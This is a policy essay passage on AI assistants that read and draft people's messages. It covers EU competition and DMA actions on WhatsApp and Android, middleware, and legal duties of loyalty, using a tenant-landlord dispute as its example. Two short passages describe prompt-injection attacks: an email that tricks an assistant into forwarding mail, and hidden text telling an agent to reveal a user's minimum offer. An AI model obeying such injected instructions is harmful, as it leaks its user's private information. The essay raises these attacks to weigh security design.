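| DSA, Article 37 | An independent auditor paid by the platform | Data and premises needed for a yearly audit | Checks only the platform's duties under the DSA |
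| DSA, Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Platform data for studying systemic risks | Covers only very large platforms and search engines |

A vetted researcher could use Article 40 of the DSA to ask X for records of what Grok wrote under real posts, which would be better evidence than a reconstruction of the feature. Nobody could use it this way for Gmail, because the DSA's heavier duties apply to services that spread information to the public, and ordinary email does not.

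For private messages, that leaves the Commission's power to test models. Its experts could test a model with invented letters, without reading anyone's mail. But to find the biases that appear in Gmail or on an iPhone, they would need to test the finished product, including its current system prompt, which the operator can change from week to week.

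## Can competition law keep the channel open?

A neutrality duty would tell an operator how to treat people's messages. Competition law works less directly: it tries to ensure that people who dislike one operator can use another. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took this approach to AI assistants twice in mid-2026, first on WhatsApp and then on Android phones.

### Meta shuts rival assistants out of WhatsApp

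Meta, which owns WhatsApp, lets businesses connect their own software to the app through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API, for example to send order notifications. AI companies used the same interface to give their assistants WhatsApp accounts, so people could message ChatGPT or Perplexity as they would a friend. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*).

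On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. A shop could still use a rival's model to answer customers' questions, because the AI only supported the shop's main business. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app, with a button, a place in the search bar and a command that brings it into people's chats.

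The Commission opened an investigation in December. On 4 March 2026, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee high enough to keep them out as effectively as the ban. In Brazil the fee was $0.0625 for each message that didn't follow a standard template, according to Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil* (2026). At that rate, 128 replies would cost an AI company $8, as much as a user pays for a month of ChatGPT Go. The European fee may have been different.

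On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

### The legal test

European investigations of this kind last almost four years on average, according to Kirkwood, and a young market can change completely in that time. The Commission can therefore impose temporary orders, called interim measures, before it reaches a final decision. To do so, it has to show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law, and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition.

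Competition law forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. The Commission found that Meta had probably held such a position in consumer messaging through WhatsApp since at least January 2023. To establish the abuse, it relied on Meta having already let rivals in. A dominant company that has never shared a facility usually has to share it only if rivals can't compete without it. The law firm Steptoe explains that an abuse is easier to show when a company withdraws access it used to give. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* makes a similar argument from a ruling about Android Auto, Google's software for cars. That ruling covers infrastructure that a company developed for others to use.

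The Commission argued that it had to act quickly because small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants, but perhaps not for much longer. If Meta AI were the only assistant that could reach people through WhatsApp for several years, its rivals might be gone before a ruling in their favor.

The Commission had used this power only once since gaining it in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Its press release dates that order to 2009, which must be a mistake. HSF Kramer's *A first in 20 years* (2019), published at the time, dates the order to 16 October 2019. The Commission's competition chief also gave the year as 2019 when she presented the WhatsApp decision (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

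### Meta's defence

Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that chatbots strained its systems, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on 20 October 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The argument about strain is hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier conduct. According to Mondaq, Turkey's competition authority noted that Meta had encouraged AI services on WhatsApp and given some of them technical support.

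Meta's claim that rivals don't need WhatsApp is more convincing for some companies than for others. Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals* reports Meta's argument that people can also find assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices. That is clearly true of ChatGPT, whose 50 million WhatsApp users were a small fraction of its total. But the Turkish authority thought WhatsApp might be close to indispensable for small companies that had built their business around messaging apps.

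After the June order, Meta complained that the Commission was letting some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The complaint is reasonable in the case of OpenAI or Microsoft, although Meta had chosen to give them free access before October 2025.

Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say it appealed to the EU's General Court in August. Meta has some reason for hope, since the court suspended an interim order against the data company IMS Health in 2001 and the Commission later withdrew that order. Even if the order against Meta survives, the Commission must still prove the abuse in full. The law firm Steptoe expects this to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it useful.

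### Italy, Brazil and Turkey

Other authorities moved faster. Italy imposed interim measures on 24 December 2025, and Meta responded by giving rivals access for a fee, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. Brazil's authority, CADE, did the same on 12 January 2026. A federal court soon suspended CADE's order, but CADE's tribunal upheld the order in March and the court later lifted the suspension.

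The dispute in Brazil then moved to price. An order that only ends a ban is easy to get around, because a high enough price has the same effect. In April, CADE (2026) upheld a fine against Meta, which was to grow every day until Meta proved that it had fully complied, and said that chatbots must be able to operate without additional charges. Turkey's authority also ordered Meta to admit rivals, on terms that would not make their services economically unviable.

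None of these orders gives rivals the same place in WhatsApp as Meta AI. With the business interface open to rivals, a tenant can show ChatGPT her draft about the boiler in one chat and paste the result into her chat with her landlord. But ChatGPT can't join that second chat the way Meta AI can, because the European order only restores the interface's old terms. An assistant that works wherever people write needs support from the phone's operating system.

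### What an assistant needs from a phone

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on large platforms the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. WhatsApp is one of them, but according to Steptoe none of the Act's duties properly covered Meta's ban. The Act applies better to Android, Google's operating system, which runs on the phones of about 60% of European mobile users. It requires Google to offer interoperability, which means letting other companies' services use the same Android features as its own, free of charge.

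On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what this means for AI assistants. Suppose the landlord wants a rival to Google's Gemini to deal with the tenant's message about the boiler. The table, based on the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, shows what the rival assistant would need.

| Need | In the landlord's case | What Google must open |
|---|---|---|
| Being called up | He holds the home button or says the assistant's name | The button, and voice activation even when the screen is off |
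| Seeing context | The assistant reads the message and finds the plumber's visit in his calendar | Data that apps store on the phone, the screen's contents, and live input from the microphone, camera and other sensors |
| Taking actions | It replies to the tenant and moves the visit | Functions inside other apps, the ability to operate apps in the background, and phone settings |
| Computing resources | It summarises the thread without an internet connection | AI models already on the phone, equal conditions for a rival's own models, and permission to run in the background |

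The Commission counts 11 features in these four groups. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12 because it treats integration with Google's own services as a separate feature. The Commission doesn't list that separately, but it includes Gmail and other Google apps among those in which an assistant must be able to act. The Commission's count is the better one to use because it is official.

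A rival that lacks any one of these would be much less useful. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, points out that most people carry a single phone, so an assistant that works badly on it can hardly reach them. She adds that Android let only one assistant, the default, search the data that apps had stored on the phone. Under the decision, Google can't limit this access to the default assistant, so the landlord could use one assistant for email and another for translation.

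Google has to make most of the changes in the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their names at the same time. The Commission's April draft had set deadlines in early 2027 for many of the features.

### Google as its rivals' examiner

The Commission let Google restrict five of the 11 features to assistants that pass certification. The five are searching data stored by apps, making suggestions based on context, acting inside apps, operating apps in the background, and changing phone settings. Google must publish its final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each applicant should get a decision within four weeks.

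Wolters Kluwer objects that these are almost exactly the features a rival needs most, and that Google will largely run the test. Google approves any outside certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can temporarily suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, but one of them is whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which two honest examiners could easily judge differently. The Commission itself had held in a 2025 decision about Apple that a gatekeeper can't decide which companies benefit from interoperability.

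The Commission also made the process harder for outsiders to monitor. Its draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports. Under the final decision, Google has to supply most of these only when the Commission asks. A rival that suspects Google of complying too slowly will therefore have less evidence for a complaint.

### Is it safe to let more assistants in?

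Google announced on 29 September that it was appealing the decision to the General Court. It said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. It also maintains that Android is already open, according to Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). The Commission disagrees, saying many of the key features are available almost exclusively to Gemini.

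The security worry is reasonable. An assistant that can read the landlord's screen, search his apps and send messages in his name could do a lot of damage if its developer were careless or dishonest. An attacker could also send him an email containing instructions that trick the assistant into forwarding his other mail.

But Gemini already has this kind of access, and somebody could try to trick it too. So Google has to argue that other companies would protect people less well, or that more assistants create more chances for something to go wrong. If each of five assistants had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 5%. However, each leak would probably affect fewer people than a leak from a single assistant that everyone used, and a landlord who installed only one assistant would still face a 1% risk.

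Some kind of certification is therefore sensible for assistants that can read and send people's messages. The problem is that Google controls the certification. A certifier that neither Google nor its rivals had chosen could run the same security tests without a stake in the result.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a conversation belongs to more than one person. The landlord can decide which assistant may read his messages with the tenant, but she has no say, even though she wrote half of them. This is equally true when he uses Gemini, but if he had more assistants to choose from, she would have even less idea which company was handling her messages.

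Google's strongest privacy argument concerns a separate decision, made the same day, that requires it to share anonymised search data with competitors. Once Google has shared the data, it can't get them back by winning in court. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes reports that Google has asked the court to suspend that obligation while the appeals continue. If those reports are accurate and complete, Google hasn't asked to suspend the Android deadlines, so they still stand. The EU's courts have so far ruled on only one request to suspend the DMA's requirements, and they refused it.

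### Connecting one messaging service to another

If the tenant dislikes WhatsApp's AI features, she can't easily leave, because her landlord and friends all use it. For this reason, the DMA also requires WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, to exchange messages with rival services that ask for it.

The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out the timetable for Meta's duty to connect rival services to WhatsApp and Messenger. The duty began with messages and files between two people, in March 2024 for WhatsApp and September 2024 for Messenger. Group chats followed in September 2025, and calls are due in September 2027. Meta has three months to connect a rival that makes a reasonable request.

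Uptake has been slow. The first two services to connect to WhatsApp, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket, did so in November 2025, 20 months after the duty began. Digitec's *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* reports that Haiket offered only a waiting list, and that WhatsApp turns third-party chats off by default. BirdyChat users can therefore reach only WhatsApp users who have found the setting and turned it on. The reviewer was in Switzerland, where the duty doesn't apply, so he or she couldn't test the connection.

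Connecting messaging services also makes privacy harder to guarantee. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) promises to maintain end-to-end encryption "as far as possible". The caveat is fair because Meta can't control what another company's app does with a message after decrypting it.

Even if the connection became popular and the tenant moved to an app with no AI, her landlord could still read a summary of her message.

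### How much would a choice of assistants help?

Choice between assistants is a good defence against a single operator that decides to steer its users' opinions. A new line in an assistant's system prompt would reach everyone if every phone had that assistant, but only a quarter of people if four assistants were equally popular. In the second case, a change that moved the assistant's own users' opinions by two points would move the average by half a point, not counting any influence people then had on each other. Users who found out could also switch more easily.

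Being able to choose between assistants is a much weaker defence against a bias in a model that several of them share. The Android decision could even encourage such sharing, because it guarantees rivals equal access to the models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano, which can summarise and proofread text. The landlord might switch to a competitor of Gemini and still read a summary written by a Google model. Rivals will also be able to install their own models, but a small company may prefer the free one already there.

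The same problem could arise between phone makers. Scott Morton thinks the Commission may need to investigate Apple's partnership with Google over Gemini, depending on how Apple complies with the DMA. If Apple's models have picked up some of Gemini's tendencies, switching from an Android phone to an iPhone might change little. Even models from unrelated companies share some tendencies.

Neither decision sets any standard for what an assistant does to a message. The criteria Wolters Kluwer describes cover competence and security, so an assistant that dropped the tenant's deadline from every email could still meet them. It wouldn't necessarily lose users to competitors either, because people can compare assistants on speed and price but rarely see how a different assistant would have written the same email.

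Many people will also stay with whatever assistant came with their phone. Manufacturers can still preinstall one and sell the default position. According to Scott Morton, Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year for such positions in search, which kept competitors from getting the queries they needed to improve. Britain's competition authority is trying to weaken defaults with a screen where Android and Chrome users would regularly choose a search service. The authority's latest draft would include AI assistants among the options, according to Macfarlanes.

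Open access is still worth having, because without it a more faithful assistant might never reach the people who want one. A developer could build an assistant that showed the tenant every change to her meaning, but if the phone didn't let it read her drafts or act in her email app, she would have to copy each message back and forth. Most people would probably give up and use the assistant already on the phone.

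## Would assistants loyal to their users solve the problem?

Open phones and messaging apps give people a choice of assistants, but every assistant on offer might still put its operator's interests first. Some proposals therefore aim to make the software between two people serve the person using it. The earliest dealt with social media feeds.

### Middleware

Middleware is independent software that users choose to filter or rank what a platform delivers. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it in 2020. Stanford HAI's *Radical proposal middleware could give consumers choices over what they see online* quotes his reason, which is that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress.

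The platform would still host everyone's accounts and posts, but it would send the posts a user might see to a company she had chosen. That company might only add labels, such as a warning that a claim is disputed, or it might decide which posts she saw and in what order. She might choose a service run by a newspaper, while her brother might choose one run by his church. Subscriptions or a share of the platform's advertising revenue could fund these services. Platforms would be unlikely to offer that share voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have to supervise the terms.

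Bluesky, a social network much like the old Twitter, has built something close to this. Anyone can run a feed for it. When a user opens the feed, its software gives Bluesky's app an ordered list of public posts to display. Independent labelling services tag posts or accounts, for instance as rude or spoilers, and each subscriber decides whether to hide the tagged posts, see a warning or ignore the tag. Bluesky's own moderation still applies in its official app. The company announced that it had passed 40 million users in autumn 2025, but that figure counts accounts, and many of those people may never have opened an independent feed.

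An assistant that rewrites the tenant's email about her boiler needs more of her trust than a feed that returns only a list of posts, because the feed can bury a post but can't change its wording. The assistant also has to read her private messages.

### What the new laws open up

Bluesky chose to give outsiders access, and Utah now requires larger rivals to do some of the same. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to build an interface, using an open technical standard, through which users can share their posts, interactions and contacts with other services. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, but the agency enforcing the act gets no extra money for this work.

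The act is a weak basis for middleware. It lets companies keep their ranking systems to themselves and doesn't require them to display a feed ranked by someone else. An outside service could build its own feed from people's posts, but only with each author's permission, and the act covers only users in Utah. If a user there has 200 friends on a platform, 40 of whom live in Utah, and half of those 40 agree, the service has a right to the posts of 20 people. The act also excludes email and other people's private messages, so it wouldn't help the tenant.

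The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) will weaken parts of the state's data-sharing law from July 2027. A social media company will no longer have to offer other social media companies equivalents of its own internal interfaces, and the amendments make clear that no company has to receive data. Someone who leaves Instagram could then take her posts with her, but Instagram wouldn't have to show her new posts to the friends who stayed.

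South Dakota's governor signed a similar law on 10 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *South Dakota Senate Bill 111* (2026). The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 111* (2026) applies from July 2027 to services with more than 100 million monthly users. Those services will have to offer continuing exports, updated at least every 24 hours, but they won't have to import anything either. Pluribus News' *States want to let social media users take their data with them* reports that at least eight other states considered such bills this year.

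One of those bills, a Californian proposal described in Legilist's *AB 2169*, would let people share their "contextual data" from one AI model with another. Stout (2026), in *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending*, writes that this data would include prompts, chat histories and uploaded files. He objects that no standard format exists and that a transcript loses its meaning outside the model that produced it. That is probably true of some data, but much of what a writing assistant learns is easy to put in plain words. For example, any competent model could use a note that the tenant never wants her deadlines removed.

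European users have fewer options. For dfom.eu's *Freedom of movement in digital Europe* (2026), app developers tried exporting accounts from LinkedIn, Instagram and X in September. Each export took between 9 and 16 steps, and none of the three platforms let users take their followers with them. The developers want a rule that every account be stored on a "personal data server" that any authorised app can read and write to. They stand to gain from such a rule, but their export test is easy to repeat.

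### Agent advocates

Middleware leaves the platform in place and changes who sorts its contents. Kapoor and colleagues want to replace more of the platform with "agent advocates", AI agents that a user controls and that act only in her interests. They would run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could gather posts from several networks into one feed, or run a group chat across different messaging apps, without waiting for the companies to connect their services. The opposite is a "platform agent", which serves the company that runs it. Real products would fall somewhere between the two.

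Kapoor and colleagues think advocates need three kinds of support:

- **Computing power and independent models.** An advocate built on a company's closed model depends on that company's goodwill. They therefore want capable models that anyone can download, and public money to help produce them. Good agents may need too much computing power to run on a phone for some time, so people would also need affordable access to servers.
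- **Shared standards.** An agent would carry credentials showing what model and tools it uses and who is answerable for it. Common protocols would let agents from different makers communicate, and "clearinghouses" would check their dealings for fraud and manipulation.
- **Market regulation.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking advocates, and might make them provide a technical interface for authorised agents. The European decision on Android is a step in this direction.

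The first of these is the most expensive. Independence from a platform protects the tenant if the platform's plans change, but it doesn't make the model neutral. Anyone can inspect a downloadable model or train it further, yet eight of the nine models that biased people's posts in Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit were downloadable.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Loyalty could come from law as well as from control over the software. Lawyers and trustees already have to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that companies holding people's personal data should owe them similar duties. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this idea into a duty not to design tools or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust the company. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act, first introduced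 in the US Senate in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress has not passed it.

Applied to a writing assistant, the duty might work out like this:

| What happens to the tenant's complaint | Breach of loyalty? |
|---|---|
| The assistant softens it because a property company pays the operator | Yes |
| The assistant softens it because users approve of soft drafts | Probably, if the operator knows that such drafts serve users badly |
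| The assistant drops the deadline by mistake | No, though the operator may have been careless |
| The assistant warns her that withholding rent could break her lease, and keeps the threat if she insists | No |
| The assistant removes the threat for the same reason and doesn't tell her | Arguably, because she can't overrule a decision she doesn't know about |

Under traditional trust law, a trustee who secretly profits from a conflict of interest has to give up the profit even if the client lost nothing. The tenant could rarely prove that the softer email delayed the repair, but a court applying this rule to the property company's payments wouldn't need that proof. The rule applies only where there is a conflict of interest, however. If a bias comes from training data and earns the operator nothing, a duty of care fits better, and then someone has to show what a careful operator would have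 done.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company that makes its money from targeted advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A legislature could require such companies to put users first, but some would lose much of their income. That duty is far easier to impose on an assistant that people pay for.

### Two loyal agents and one boiler

Suppose the tenant and her landlord each have a perfectly loyal agent that reads incoming messages and drafts outgoing ones. The landlord's regular plumber can't fix the boiler until Monday, but an emergency plumber could do it on Friday for $150 more. The tenant would be willing to manage until Monday with a borrowed heater if she got at least $60 off the rent. Waiting until Monday with a rent reduction between $60 and $150 would therefore leave both better off than a Friday repair.

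Loyalty helps most when an assistant reads messages for its user. If the landlord's agent summarized the tenant's email as "tenant unhappy about heating", it would be failing him, because he is about to lose rent and needs to know about the deadline. His interest and hers coincide here. But if he had told the agent to hide unpleasant messages, an agent loyal to his instructions would hide her email, while one loyal to his interests would still show it to him.

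Drafting is harder because each agent has a reason to hide how far its user would go. If her agent says she needs $180 and the landlord's says he can't exceed $40, they may never find the range in which they could agree. The landlord then pays $150 to avoid an inconvenience that $60 would have covered, so $90 is wasted even though both agents were loyal.

The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers suggest a possible minimum for what loyal assistants owe the person on the other side. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to an opponent, but a claim about what a client would settle for doesn't ordinarily count as one. By that standard, the tenant's agent couldn't invent a sick baby, but it could bluff about the $60. Agents probably need stricter rules than lawyers in some respects, because an agent could search years of correspondence for the other person's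 weak points. The landlord's agent shouldn't time an offer for the day the tenant's messages suggest she is short of money. If her email mentions a smell of gas, the agent should alert the landlord immediately, even if that weakens his bargaining position.

His agent has to read the message she sends, but not the angry draft she wrote before it. Her agent should keep her $60 minimum private, and his should do the same with his plumber's quotes. If one company runs both agents on its servers, it holds both sides' secrets, and she has to trust the company to keep them separate. Running the agents on separate devices avoids this, but his agent could still keep everything she has ever written to him. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could view paid articles and then provably forget them. If this technique worked reliably, it could also let his agent read her message without building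 a file on her.

Loyal agents might or might not improve the exchange. Two skilful agents might agree on $100 in seconds, with no harsh words. But if one is much better at bargaining, it could push the figure close to what its user wants, and landlords can usually afford better agents than tenants can. Kapoor and colleagues propose that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents, but that works poorly for a tenant who can't choose her landlord.

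The closest experimental evidence comes from Huq and colleagues' study of suggested messages. Its "individual" suggestions resemble those of a crude loyal agent, and its "relational" suggestions resemble those of a mediator. Only the relational suggestions made the groups more mixed. Kapoor and colleagues distrust go-betweens because today's platforms are self-interested. But a go-between that both people choose, and that neither pays more than the other, could privately ask each person for their limit and propose $105. People in disputes use both lawyers and mediators, and the tenant may likewise want both a loyal agent and a mediator.

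### Who would run them, and for whom?

Loyal assistants need funding that doesn't come from selling influence. Many people who run feeds and labelling services on Bluesky are volunteers. Volunteers may be enough to maintain a list of posts about birds, but not to run software that handles millions of private inboxes. Subscriptions would work for some users. The tenant writing in her third language may need a loyal assistant more than most people and be less able to pay for it, so a tenants' union, a library or the state would have to provide one. She would then depend on that body's honesty.

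Demand for loyal assistants is also unproven. Stout points out that people already keep accounts on several networks and can download their data. He also cites research finding that compulsory interoperability in China gave consumers little convenience and mostly helped other large platforms. Kapoor and colleagues concede that hundreds of millions of people use platforms' chatbots although alternatives exist. None of this shows that people would refuse an equally convenient loyal assistant, since few have had the chance to try one so far.

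Security is a stronger objection. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for technology companies, asked South Dakota's governor to veto the state's law because its interfaces could become "backdoors" for criminals. In a dispute, the attacker could be the other party. For example, a landlord could hide text in his email instructing the tenant's agent to reveal the lowest sum she would accept. A clearinghouse might catch this, but it would have to see the messages, which would put another company between landlord and tenant.

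Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because a platform bundles many functions and a clearinghouse would have one. This isn't very reassuring, because Western Union became powerful while doing little more than carrying telegrams. A popular enough middleware provider or agent developer could gain the same kind of power, and its owners could later sell the company or change its purpose. Users are safer if they can take their records elsewhere, which is a better argument for California's bill than any about social media.

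Critics of middleware fear instead that people will choose services that tell them what they already believe. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) responds to critics who thought middleware wouldn't stem toxic content and might intensify it. He describes its purpose as reducing platforms' power over political speech, and middleware could do that even if the content got no better. The fear of one-sided feeds may also be exaggerated, since attitudes didn't measurably change when Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content people saw. But an agent that flatters both sides of a dispute could do more harm than a feed. A loyal agent should tell its users when they are wrong, as a good lawyer does with clients.

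Even an agent with no advertisers and an honest owner runs on a model. That model could accurately relay the tenant's deadline to her landlord and still shift what she posts about an execution. Choosing among several drafts, as Röttger and colleagues did, might reduce the shift, but a loyal developer would have to do this even if users liked the results less.
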